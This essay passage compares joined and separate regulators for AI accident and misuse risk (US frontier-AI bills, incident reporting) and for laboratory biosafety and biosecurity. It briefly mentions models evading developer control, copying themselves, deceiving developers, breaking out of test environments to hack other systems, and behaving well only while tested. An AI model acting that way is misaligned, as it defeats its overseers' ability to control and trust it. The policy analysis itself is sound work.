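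The bill's definition of catastrophic risk is close to California's. It covers three kinds of conduct by a model:

- helping with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, in ways that aren't publicly available
- carrying out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

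When a model helps someone with a weapon, it will usually be misuse, and when a model evades control, it is loss of control. An unsupervised cyberattack could be either, because a criminal might have started the agent and left it running, or the agent might have attacked a system while doing a harmless task. The definition depends on what the model did and whether a human was supervising it, so the regulator wouldn't need to establish whether anyone intended the harm.

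The list of reportable incidents also resembles California's, but it drops the requirement that stolen weights or loss of control cause death or injury. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that three of the four triggers require no harm, and that the deadline had fallen from 15 days in the June draft to 72 hours. The developer would have to report the theft and the self-copying to the Under Secretary through the same confidential mechanism. If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, whether from a person or the model, the developer would also have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency.

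The bill requires developers to report "loss of control", but its definitions section doesn't define the term. Existing definitions vary widely, as *The Loss of Control Playbook* showed. Developers might have to report the blackout if the regulator chose a broad definition, but probably not if it chose a narrow one. California might not require them to report it either.

Larger developers would face heavier duties. All frontier developers would have to report incidents. Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a risk framework, register with the government and pay for an annual audit. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would need continuing assessment by a licensed "independent verification organization". These organisations could hire specialists for parts of the work,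 and the Under Secretary could set up expert panels on particular catastrophic risks to advise on licences. A biologist and a specialist in AI deception could therefore work on separate questions under the same regulator.

The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million per violation per day. Auditors who found such a risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary. The emergency power would cover both a model that criminals were about to exploit and one that was escaping its developer's control.

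The bill was introduced on 23 July and referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and to the Science Committee for the parts in its jurisdiction (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In August, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pushing for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

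Trahan released a revised version of the July bill in November. It would place the work in an Office of AI Security within the Commerce Department and require reports of near misses and of models that deceive their developers. If a developer stops a model from copying itself before any weights get out, other developers could still learn from the attempt. The July bill would have barred states from adding their own duties on frontier-AI transparency, auditing and incident reporting, a provision aimed at laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The revised bill doesn't override stronger state laws, according to Hashim and colleagues.

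### Other federal proposals

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. According to their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the act would include mandatory safety frameworks, incident reporting, outside checks, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop dangerous models, and states could still adopt stronger protections. In arguing for it, Jacobs mentioned models that break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems, which combines a containment failure with the kind of harm a hacker might do. By 4 December the sponsors had turned the outline into a discussion draft for comment, but nobody had yet formally introduced it.

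The third bill, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would create a licensing system under which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. CSIS notes that OpenAI publicly advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023. All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues call the FRONTIER Act the least prescriptive of the three. None of the bills proposes separate regulators for accidents and misuse.

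In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlines legislation that calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies and government power to block risky training. He also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait seems mainly meant to guard against loss of control, but the outside testers and resident evaluators could look for either accident or misuse risks. Amodei has a stake in these rules because Anthropic would have to follow them and could afford to comply more easily than a small competitor.

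Other proposals would assign parts of this oversight elsewhere. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm, according to a July news report reposted by Lieu's office, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). The department would consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The July FRONTIER Act would have let federal officials restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through the Commerce Secretary's orders, so Congress could not have passed both bills unchanged. The bills differ on whether Homeland Security or Commerce should be able to shut down a model, but either department would deal with both accidents and attacks.

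Moran has also proposed the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which would send reports to the Commerce Department. According to PYMNTS, developers would have seven days to report certain dangerous incidents, including models attempting to evade human oversight, and the department would have to tell Congress about the most serious within 48 hours. In the Senate, Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* aims to improve tracking of "security and safety incidents" in AI, so it too would cover accidents and misuse in one law.

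A bipartisan bill reported on 18 November would create a review board for cyber and AI, according to *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The US Cyber Safety Review Board investigated major intrusions from 2022 until the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025. The new proposal came amid a series of technology outages. Outages can result from attacks or from accidents, such as the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed millions of Windows computers in July 2024. A board responsible for both could start investigating before anyone knew the cause.

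### Writing the standards centre into law

The Commerce Department created CAISI by its own decision and could abolish it the same way. Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9363, would establish it in statute and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, up from at most $10 million that Congress provided for 2026. Obernolte called the new figure insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it until the sponsors better understood what the centre needs.

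The text before the House Science Committee (2026) keeps CAISI inside the standards institute, under the Under Secretary for Standards and Innovation. The FRONTIER Act would give regulation to a different under secretary. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong essay, notes that the July bill never mentions CAISI, although the June draft gave CAISI's director broadly the same responsibilities. The essay expresses doubt that a new office would be an improvement, but also has low expectations of CAISI, citing its thin resources and the departures of Chris Fall and Paul Christiano.

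If Congress passed both bills, the Commerce Department would have one office that tests models and another that regulates their developers. The regulator would have to get test results from the testing office or pay for its own. The institutional split would be between testing and enforcement, and each office could still deal with both accidents and misuse.

None of these federal bills had become law by 4 December 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when unfinished bills lapse and their sponsors have to reintroduce them.

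### Ordinary accidents and ordinary crimes

Most AI failures and most crimes committed with AI are too small for the frontier laws to cover. In the United States, each industry's regulator usually handles the failures. The road-safety agency requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving, and the Food and Drug Administration receives reports of deaths and injuries linked to medical devices, including those that use AI. If someone poisons one person with a chatbot's help, the police handle the case. The chatbot's developer might not have to report it to any AI regulator, because one victim is far below the 50-person threshold.

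The blackout is large enough to concern the AI regulators, but they might not hear about it. The utility would report it to the Department of Energy on a form that also covers sabotage and cyberattacks, so energy officials would learn of accidents and attacks through the same channel. Nothing in that process requires the utility to tell the model's developer or the office that oversees it. If the same model was running other grids, the developer and that office would be best placed to warn those utilities, but they might be the last to hear about the blackout.

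The table shows how far each arrangement joins accident and misuse oversight, with the bills as they stood in early December 2026.

| Body or law | Risks covered | What it can compel | Joined or split |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Misuse and loss of control | Nothing | Joined in research; no duty to report incidents |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Mainly weapons and cyber misuse | Nothing | Mostly misuse; no duty to report incidents |
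| EU AI Office and code of practice | Weapons, cyber offence, loss of control, manipulation, and serious harm from ordinary failures | Documents, evaluations, changes to a model, withdrawal, fines | Joined, with one reporting channel |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic misuse and loss of control | Published frameworks, incident reports, fines | Joined, but most incidents count only if someone is hurt |
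| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as California | Published frameworks, incident reports, fines | Joined, in a financial regulator |
| US industry regulators and police | Ordinary accidents and crimes | Reports, recalls, prosecution | Split by industry, and between regulators and police |
| FRONTIER Act (introduced July, revised November) | Catastrophic misuse and loss of control | Audits, incident reports, emergency suspension, fines | Joined, in the Commerce Department |
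| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Public safety and national security risks from frontier models | Frameworks, incident reports, emergency stops, fines | Joined, in the Commerce Department |
| MONITOR Act (introduced) | Risks from advanced models | Approval before release | Joined, in the Commerce Department |
| AI Kill Switch Act (introduced) | Catastrophic harm from AI systems | Emergency slowdown or shutdown | Joined, in Homeland Security |
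| Cyber and AI review board (proposed) | Cyber and AI incidents | Depends on the final bill | Joined for investigations |
| Bill to put the standards centre into law (through committee) | The centre's existing work | No power to block a model | Testing separate from the proposed regulator |

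## The case for separate institutions

Most of the AI laws and bills now under discussion would make the same office responsible for misuse and loss of control. Supporters of separate institutions think this is a mistake, because an accident inspector needs people to admit their errors, while a security official has to assume that somebody may be lying.

### Attackers study the defence

A laboratory that has recorded its needle injuries for ten years can estimate next year's total reasonably well, because the hazard doesn't adapt to precautions such as better gloves. Deliberate attacks are much harder to predict. There are few past cases, and the next attack may not resemble the last, as *Assessing Cyberbiosecurity Vulnerabilities and Infrastructure Resilience* points out.

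More data would not fully solve the problem, because an attacker can respond to the forecast. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine experts who rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who learns the ranking avoids the top two, expecting the defenders to be ready for them, and the bottom two, which probably wouldn't work. The attacker therefore chooses the third, so the two attacks the experts ranked most likely have no chance of happening.

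Keeping the ranking secret doesn't always help. In another of their examples, an attacker can carry out only one of two plans. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded against an undefended target. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, cutting the deaths from it to 100,000, or lightly against both, cutting the deaths from either to 200,000.

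If the attacker knows no more than the defender, the attacker will choose B. Heavy protection against B then saves an expected 540,000 lives (0.6 × 900,000), while light protection against both saves 480,000 (0.6 × 800,000). But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, and the attacker uses it. Otherwise the attacker falls back on A, which succeeds 30% of the time. Heavy protection against B still saves 540,000 lives, but light protection against both now saves 576,000:

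0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

The best defence has changed, although the defender has learned nothing new about either plan.

In 2008 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government, criticised a Department of Homeland Security model for assessing the risk that terrorists would release any of 28 biological agents. The model treated the terrorists' choices as random events, with probabilities that experts supplied. The committee wanted the model to calculate those probabilities from the terrorists' goals and what they could see of American defences, and it advised against using the existing version for decisions. A second committee concluded in 2010 that nobody could meaningfully combine the risks of terrorism and natural disasters into one indicator, according to Security Today's *Report Reviews DHS Approach To Risk Analysis* (2010). A single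 AI regulator would have a similar problem deciding whether its next ten employees should work on blackouts or on stolen model weights.

Even with separate agencies, Congress would have to make that comparison when setting their budgets. The federal government has attempted such comparisons. The 2011 *Strategic National Risk Assessment* describes a quantitative comparison of deliberate threats with natural and accidental hazards as one of its central accomplishments. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), the source of the warning against a single indicator, still calls it reasonable in principle to break risk down into threat, vulnerability and consequences. The council also acknowledged that historical data are inadequate for some rare natural disasters.

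One organisation can use different methods for different risks. *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) presents an eight-month study of modified influenza viruses and coronaviruses by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. The study assessed biosafety risk quantitatively and biosecurity risk only semi-quantitatively, with separate data and analysis for each. The need for different specialists is a good reason to have two teams, but both could belong to the same organisation.

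The contrast between accidents and attacks is also weaker for AI than for needles. Developers replace their models often, so an accident rate measured on one model may not predict the rate for the next. A model that recognised a safety test might also behave well until the test ended, so loss of control could involve adaptation too. If adaptation is the reason for having two institutions, loss of control belongs with the security body.

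### Separate rules for AI

Lin and colleagues distinguish between AI safety and AI security, and the same harm can fall into either category. If a medical AI misreads an X-ray, that is a safety problem if the cause was a flaw in the image, but a security problem if somebody poisoned the AI's training data. They want policymakers to write targeted rules for each category. Safety rules would emphasise robustness and testing before release, while security rules would require cybersecurity standards and incident response. They also think the distinction would help funders decide how much to spend on each kind of risk.

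This argument supports two sets of rules, but Lin and colleagues don't ask for two regulators. They call for unified risk management, with safety engineers and cybersecurity experts on the same teams and an integrated process for handling incidents. Their main reason is that safety and security depend on each other. For example, an emergency shutdown mechanism is a safety measure, but it needs protection from attackers who might disable it.

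Improving security can harm safety, and vice versa. Training a model to resist attacks may make it less accurate for ordinary users, and fixing a safety flaw may introduce a new security weakness. Two regulators that didn't consult each other could therefore order changes that undermine each other. The paper is conceptual and doesn't compare how joint and separate regulators perform, so it supports separate expertise more strongly than separate institutions.

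### Candour and suspicion

The person who caused an accident is often the best witness to it. Suppose an engineer gave an AI agent more access to a power grid than it needed, and the agent nearly caused a blackout. She is more likely to report this to an office that would correct the procedure than to one that might also investigate her for sabotage. The report is most useful if other utilities can read it, since they may have made the same mistake.

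A security body has good reasons to vet staff, keep its suspicions from the people it suspects, and restrict details that could help the next attacker. How often these practices discourage accident reports is an empirical question, but an engineer could reasonably hesitate to confide in an office that handles both accidents and attacks.

The crash of TWA Flight 800 shows how accident investigation and criminal investigation can conflict. The Boeing 747 exploded off Long Island in July 1996, killing all 230 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents and has no power to prosecute, worked on the wreckage alongside the FBI, which suspected a bomb or a missile. Early on, prosecutors kept the board's staff from interviewing eyewitnesses themselves. The FBI closed its case in November 1997 after finding no evidence of a crime. The board kept investigating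 and concluded in 2000 that fuel vapour in a tank had exploded, most likely because of a short circuit.

Supporters of separation can point out that the board, which was not looking for suspects, kept working for almost three years after the criminal case ended and identified a hazard that other aircraft shared. But having two bodies also caused the dispute over witnesses, at a time when nobody knew whether the explosion was an accident. Congress later passed a law requiring the board to give the FBI priority if the Attorney General, after consulting the board's chair, finds signs of an intentional criminal act.

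AI regulators would need a similar rule. If a developer finds a copy of its model on an outside server, it may not know at first whether a thief or the model put it there. Two offices might both claim the case, or each might wait for the other to act. Other cases may never fit either office well. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute notes that carmakers must account for "ordinary abuse" of their vehicles, even where the law or a contract prohibits it. The essay also describes chatbot users whose very long conversations weaken the model's safety training. Those users may be breaking the terms of service without meaning any harm.

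The need for secrecy doesn't always depend on whether an event was an accident. Reports of innocent faults can help attackers, and publicity about security can sometimes help the defender. Brown and Cox argue that credible information about countermeasures may persuade attackers that a plan isn't worth trying. A single agency could decide case by case what to publish. It could also have a confidential reporting unit that withholds names from the agency's investigators, although engineers would have to trust the unit to do so.

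### Rewards and the neglected task

Even an agency that handled secrecy well would have limited staff time. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies how an employer should pay someone whose tasks compete for their time. Its leading example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests measured badly or not at all.

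In a simple version of the model, a worker puts effort *t*₁ into one task and *t*₂ into another. The employer sees only *x* = *t*₁ + *ε*, a measure of the first task that includes some random error *ε*, and has no measure of the second. The employer pays *w* = *αx* + *β*, where *β* is a fixed wage and *α* is the rate of bonus. If the worker does some of both tasks, the best bonus rate is

*α* = (*B*₁ − *B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / [1 + *rσ*²(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂)]

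*B*₁ and *B*₂ are the employer's benefits from a little more effort on each task. *C*₁₂ is how much extra effort on one task raises the worker's cost of effort on the other, while *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ are how quickly each task becomes more costly as the worker does more of it. The denominator reduces the bonus when the worker dislikes risk (*r*) or the measure is noisy (*σ*²).

The important term here follows the minus sign in the numerator. When the tasks compete for effort, *C*₁₂ is positive, so the bonus should be smaller, and smaller still if the unmeasured task is valuable. This holds even if the employer can measure the first task perfectly. If work on one task makes the other easier, *C*₁₂ is negative and the bonus should be larger.

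Holmstrom and Milgrom consider two remedies. The employer can drop the bonus, since people will do some work for a fixed wage and divide it as instructed. The employer can also give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another, then reward the first person without drawing effort away from the other tasks.

An inspector might have 100 hours to spend at one laboratory. Security work produces results a supervisor can count, such as locks tested and background checks completed. Accident prevention depends more on watching people work and hearing about their near misses, which is harder to measure. If the harm prevented by each kind of work, in arbitrary units, is ten times the square root of the hours spent on it, the first few hours of each do the most good.

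On a fixed wage, the inspector spends 50 hours on each kind of check and prevents 141 units of harm. If the agency offers a bonus for security checks, an inspector who cares only about pay spends all 100 hours on security. The supervisor sees twice as much security work, but the harm prevented falls to 100 units. If the agency instead employs a separate inspector for each kind of check, each working 50 hours, and a bonus persuades the security inspector to work ten more, together they prevent 148 units.

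| Arrangement | Security hours | Accident hours | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| One inspector, fixed wage | 50 | 50 | 141 |
| One inspector, security bonus | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Two inspectors, security bonus | 60 | 50 | 148 |
| One inspector, fixed wage, after 10 hours of preparation | 45 | 45 | 134 |
| Two inspectors, security bonus, after 10 hours of preparation each | 50 | 40 | 134 |

Most of the improvement comes from dropping the bonus, which raises the total from 100 to 141 without a second inspector. Splitting the job adds only seven more units, and the agency has to pay for the extra ten hours. Duplicated work can cancel that gain. In the last two rows, every inspector first spends ten hours learning the building and reading its records, and two inspectors then do no better than one on a fixed wage.

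The example exaggerates how far inspectors respond to money, since many would keep working on accidents out of conscience. It also assumes that accident prevention is harder to measure than security. The opposite could be true for AI, because a developer may count software failures more easily than thefts that nobody noticed, and a joint office might then neglect security. Holmstrom and Milgrom caution that employers can't always separate tasks, and that their model of dividing jobs leaves out cases where work on one task helps with another. An inventory of vials can reveal both a careless technician and a thief, so assigning it to only one inspector could deprive the other of useful information.

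Congress can reward or punish an agency through its budget, powers and public hearings. Biber (2009) argues in *Too Many Things to Do* that agencies therefore tend to neglect goals that are hard to measure and conflict with more measurable ones. This can happen even if an agency's staff share Congress's goals. Biber's main case is the US Forest Service, which has to produce timber and protect wildlife. Timber sales are easier to count than rare animals, which are hard even to find. As timber became more valuable, the service increasingly allowed logging in areas it had previously protected.

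Congress has sometimes split agencies whose tasks conflicted. In 2002 it divided the Immigration and Naturalization Service, which had both helped immigrants with their applications and enforced the law against them. A joint AI agency could have a similar conflict between inspectors, who need cooperation, and investigators, who pursue suspects. According to Biber, a separate agency can also build its mission around a goal that is hard to measure and recruit people who care about it. An accident office might therefore protect work that a joint agency would drop after a frightening attack.

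The best-known split, that of the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, is a weaker precedent because it kept accident and misuse risk together. Critics had said that the commission regulated safety poorly because it also developed nuclear power, so Congress separated regulation from promotion by creating the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The new commission oversees protection against sabotage and theft as well as reactor accidents.

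Biber thinks splitting agencies has a limited role because many goals are too closely connected. Separate agencies for logging, mining, grazing and recreation on the same land would have to coordinate constantly, perhaps through another agency with several conflicting goals. Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, also treat coordination as an inevitable challenge when Congress gives power to more than one agency. Two AI regulators would likewise oversee the same models. If the accident regulator wanted a developer to publish a fault so that users could protect themselves, and the security regulator wanted to keep it secret until the developer had fixed it, somebody would have to decide between them.

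## The case for a single authority

Supporters of a single authority would settle such a dispute inside one agency, ideally under a rule made in advance. Snyder, Epstein and colleagues (2025) suggest such a rule for laboratories in *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority to Safeguard U.S. Leadership*. A laboratory would normally tell the public about accidents and near misses, but if an attacker had exploited a weakness, the laboratory would wait until somebody had fixed it before telling the public.

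Supporters also worry about cases that neither agency would take if there were two. In December 2022, a code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, followed up a complaint about cars parked at a supposedly empty warehouse. The warehouse held nearly a thousand mice, samples of human blood and about twenty infectious agents, including HIV and what appeared to be tuberculosis. The business there seems to have mainly packaged fraudulent Covid-19 and pregnancy tests.

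The FBI looked for evidence of terrorism, found none and handed the case back to local officials. The CDC sent a team from the select agent programme, which tested nothing and concluded from the labels that the warehouse held no select agents, although many containers had no legible label. The CDC then decided it had no authority to help with testing or cleaning up, and nobody investigated the samples thoroughly before they were destroyed. Snyder and colleagues count fourteen local, state and federal agencies in the investigation, and officials reported confusion about who was responsible for what.

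A merged agency could not have ended its work so easily after finding no terrorism or no select agents, because it would still have been responsible for whatever problems remained. But federal biosafety and biosecurity rules mostly don't apply to a privately funded laboratory with unlisted germs, so a merged agency with the same powers would have had little to enforce. Most people who want to merge the agencies therefore also want to give the new one wider powers.

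### Proposals for a US agency

In 2024 three specialists in biosafety and biosecurity policy proposed a National Biosafety and Biosecurity Agency that would be a "one-stop shop" for laboratories. It would run the select agent programme and oversee dual-use research of concern, which is legitimate research whose results could easily be used to cause serious harm. It would also oversee the checks that DNA manufacturers make to see whether a customer is ordering part of a dangerous pathogen. The agency would take over responsibility for import permits, the shipping of infectious substances and the care of laboratory animals.

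The agency could write binding rules, inspect laboratories and penalise violations, regardless of who funded the research or whether it was classified. It would keep a national register of laboratories at the two highest biosafety levels. It would take over the budgets of the existing programmes it absorbed, but it would also need new money, because much of its work is not done by any agency now. To avoid a conflict of interest, it would not carry out or fund high-risk research.

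Snyder and colleagues propose a similar agency, which they call a bioresponsibility authority. It would report directly to the president and take over the select agent programme and the import permits for human and animal pathogens. Its regulations would replace the White House's 2024 policy on dual-use research. NIH and the CDC would still write their safety manuals, but the authority would coordinate the updates and turn the core requirements into enforceable rules.

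Under this plan, a private company that wanted to make a flu virus spread more easily would need approval from a panel inside the authority, which would weigh the benefits against the risks and could refuse. For less dangerous dual-use research, the company could review the project itself and begin work, and the authority would overrule it only for an egregious error. The authority would also monitor sales of equipment that has few other uses, such as protective suits for the highest-containment laboratories, to find places that should have registered.

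The two plans differ in how they would treat people who report mistakes. The 2024 plan would put incident reports, a whistleblower hotline, investigations and enforcement in one agency. Snyder and colleagues would send the reports to a semi-independent board insulated from the inspectors. Regulators could not base a penalty on a report except for recklessness, intentional misconduct or fraud. The board would take reports of both safety and security incidents, so a technician who found a vial missing would not have to decide which kind of incident it was.

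The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, has a different explanation of why nobody is responsible for some problems. It argues that each agency notices only the risks that its existing tools can address. An export control office overlooks dangers that never cross a border. A researcher whose organism isn't a select agent may conclude that the work raises no security concerns.

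The federation sets seven requirements for any new institution:

- It identifies a problem before choosing a tool.
- It draws on several sectors to decide what is dangerous.
- It covers research from start to finish, including privately funded work.
- It can create new kinds of rules.
- It tests those rules before applying them widely.
- It sees them through to implementation.
- It revises them regularly, as programmers revise software.

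These requirements don't determine how many agencies there should be. The federation calls piecemeal reform inadequate and wants a consolidated capability, but it leaves the new body's location and division of powers to political negotiation. A congressional commission on biotechnology unanimously recommended a consolidated capability in 2025. Section 6 of the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026, a bill before Congress, would require the White House to look for gaps and for opportunities to consolidate, and to write a plan.

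As evidence that delay does harm, the federation notes that the government took thirteen years to update its guidance on screening DNA orders. It estimates that an agency built to its requirements would have had screening in place within 18 months, but this is a guess, since no such agency has ever existed. Congress would probably have had to pass a law to make screening compulsory, with or without a new agency.

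The *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), from Senators Rand Paul and Gary Peters, is much narrower. It would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board with nine members: an executive director who is a life scientist, five other scientists, two national security experts and one biosafety expert. Federal agencies could not fund high-risk research without the board's approval. The board would decide by majority vote within 120 days and, in the same decision, set minimum requirements for containment, security and staff reliability. Researchers whose project unexpectedly became high-risk would have to pause it within 24 hours.

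The bill authorises $30 million a year from 2026 to 2035 and allows up to 25 staff besides the board members. The board would not take over any existing programme and could not stop a privately funded experiment. A Senate committee approved the bill 11 to 2 in July 2025, as Herrin reports in *Senate Committee Advances Risky Research and Royalty Transparency Bills*. The bill went onto the Senate's calendar that September and will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. A US policy of July 2026 provides for its own review body.

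| Proposal | Main functions | Powers | Funding | What it would absorb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Biosafety and Biosecurity Agency | Laboratory safety and security, dual-use research, DNA orders, animal care | Binding rules, inspections, penalties | Budgets of existing programmes, plus new money | Select agent programme, import permits, shipping and animal-care rules |
| Bioresponsibility authority | Laboratory safety and security, dual-use research, DNA orders, technical advice | Binding rules, inspections, penalties, veto over the riskiest research | Would include money for biosafety research and training | Select agent programme, import permits, dual-use policy |
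| Federation of American Scientists' requirements | Finding and addressing risks that no agency covers | Creating and testing new kinds of rules | No figure | Left open |
| Life Sciences Research Security Board | Review of high-risk research with federal funding | Veto over federal funding, minimum safety and security controls | $30 million a year | Nothing |

### Canada's merged system

Canada already has much of what these proposals describe. Parliament passed the Human Pathogens and Toxins Act in 2009, and the full licensing system began in December 2015. With some exemptions, anyone who wants to grow, store, import or transfer a human pathogen in Risk Group 2 or above needs a licence from the Public Health Agency of Canada. The rule covers private companies as well as universities with government grants. Around 95% of the licensed facilities work with Risk Group 2 organisms, such as salmonella,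 which the US select agent programme mostly does not cover.

The act lists pathogens, but an unlisted organism still counts if it fits the definition of a risk group. A scientist who creates a new virus therefore has to work out how serious the disease would be, how readily it would spread and whether doctors could treat it. If the virus belongs in Risk Group 3, the law applies at once, even if officials haven't listed it yet.

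Canada covers both risks in one law without treating every laboratory worker as a possible terrorist. Its strictest security rules apply to a list of "security sensitive" pathogens and toxins that would be especially useful to an attacker, including anthrax bacteria and Ebola virus. People who work with these need a government security clearance or must be accompanied and supervised by someone who has one. A technician who works with salmonella doesn't need a clearance.

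Licence holders report accidental releases, laboratory infections and missing pathogens to the same agency, which publishes yearly figures on laboratory incidents. Its regulatory arm, the Centre for Biosecurity, assumes that most laboratories will comply if they understand the rules and have the means to follow them. It usually asks for a correction first, and can then revoke a licence or seek a prosecution.

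Even Canada divides oversight by whether a pathogen infects people, animals or plants, as the US select agent programme does. The Canadian Food Inspection Agency oversees work with animal and plant pathogens, although a single biosafety standard covers human pathogens and most animal ones. Each regulator handles both accidents and misuse. The Canadian system shows that one regulator can license a whole country's laboratories and vet the people who handle the most dangerous pathogens, but not that Canada has fewer accidents or thefts than it would with two regulators.

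### The Winnipeg laboratory

The Public Health Agency of Canada also runs the National Microbiology Laboratory in Winnipeg, which works with some of the most dangerous viruses. The witness list in openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #38 for Canada-China Relations* shows that the laboratory's head is a vice-president of the agency. The same president therefore oversees both the regulator and one of the most sensitive laboratories it regulates.

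A parliamentary committee found that CSIS, Canada's intelligence service, warned senior health officials in August 2018 about possible insider threats involving a married couple, both scientists at the laboratory (Cooper, 2024). Nobody immediately restricted the couple's access to sensitive materials. Seven months after the warning, live samples of Ebola and henipaviruses left Winnipeg for the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. The agency removed the scientists from the laboratory in the summer of 2019, according to a parliamentary debate on openparliament.ca, and dismissed them in January 2021.

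Members of Parliament then had trouble finding out what had happened. In 2021 the House of Commons reprimanded the agency's president for withholding documents. It had not reprimanded anyone outside Parliament since 1913, according to The Scientist's *Canadian Official Reprimanded for Withholding Winnipeg Lab Info*.

In November 2024 Canada's House of Commons published the committee's interim report, *The Nexus Between Science and National Security in Canada*. One of its recommendations would add an outside check on the agency by having someone in the Privy Council Office, the department that serves the prime minister, work with the agency's security officer to report to a parliamentary committee every year on new security measures. The agency's defenders told the committee that the agency had called in CSIS and the police, revoked the couple's clearances and removed the threat.

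The affair is weak evidence against joining biosafety and biosecurity. The agency caused the delay in its role as an employer, and the same thing could have happened in a country with a separate biosecurity regulator. Canada had a separate security body, CSIS, which gave the warning but depended on the health agency to act on it. The affair is better evidence against letting an agency regulate its own laboratory. To suspend the laboratory's licence, the Centre for Biosecurity would have had to act against colleagues and embarrass its own president.

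### Merging and independence

People who propose a single authority often argue that the same body should handle both accidents and misuse, and that the overseer should be independent of whoever runs, funds or promotes the research. Existing systems show that a country can do either without the other.

| | Accidents and misuse joined | Accidents and misuse separate |
|---|---|---|
| **Overseer independent of laboratories and funders** | The proposed US agencies and review board | Britain, with a workplace-safety regulator for accidents and a counter-terrorism office for security |
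| **Overseer also runs or funds laboratories** | The US select agent programme; Canada's public health agency | The NIH Guidelines, which cover only biosafety |

Britain is an awkward example for advocates of a single authority. Snyder and colleagues praise Britain, Canada and Switzerland for having more cohesive systems than the United States. But although Britain has simplified its rules and given laboratory safety to an independent regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, a separate body, the National Counter Terrorism Security Office, oversees security for pathogens that terrorists might use.

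In *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017), the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, assessed the select agent programme against five elements of effective oversight: independence, the ability to perform reviews, technical expertise, transparency and the authority to enforce requirements. None of these depends on whether one body handles both accident risk and malicious-actor risk.

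The programme did poorly on independence, because the CDC and the Department of Agriculture run it and both have laboratories registered with it. GAO also found that the programme had not formally assessed which activities were riskiest, so its inspectors might be spending their time on less risky ones. Safety lapses had continued under its oversight. In 2015, for example, the Defense Department discovered that one of its laboratories had accidentally sent live anthrax bacteria to nearly 200 others over twelve years, though nobody became infected.

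GAO made 11 recommendations, and the programme has since carried out all of them without a new agency. Staff from the CDC and the Department of Agriculture now lead inspections of each other's laboratories. The programme also paid for an outside review of its structure and began scheduling inspections by risk. Supporters of an independent agency can object that two partners who inspect each other still have a reason to be lenient. But the changes show that Congress has options besides creating a new agency or doing nothing.

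Conflicts of interest also arise when the body that pays for research decides whether that research is dangerous. From 2017 to 2024, the Department of Health and Human Services had a committee to review projects that might create more dangerous pandemic pathogens. The committee received only four. Yet in a survey of US biosafety and biosecurity professionals, 53 of 368 respondents at federally funded institutions (14%) said that their workplace did research that might produce such pathogens. Snyder and colleagues think this is probably an overestimate, because several respondents may have worked at the same institution and some may have misunderstood the definition, but four projects still looks low.

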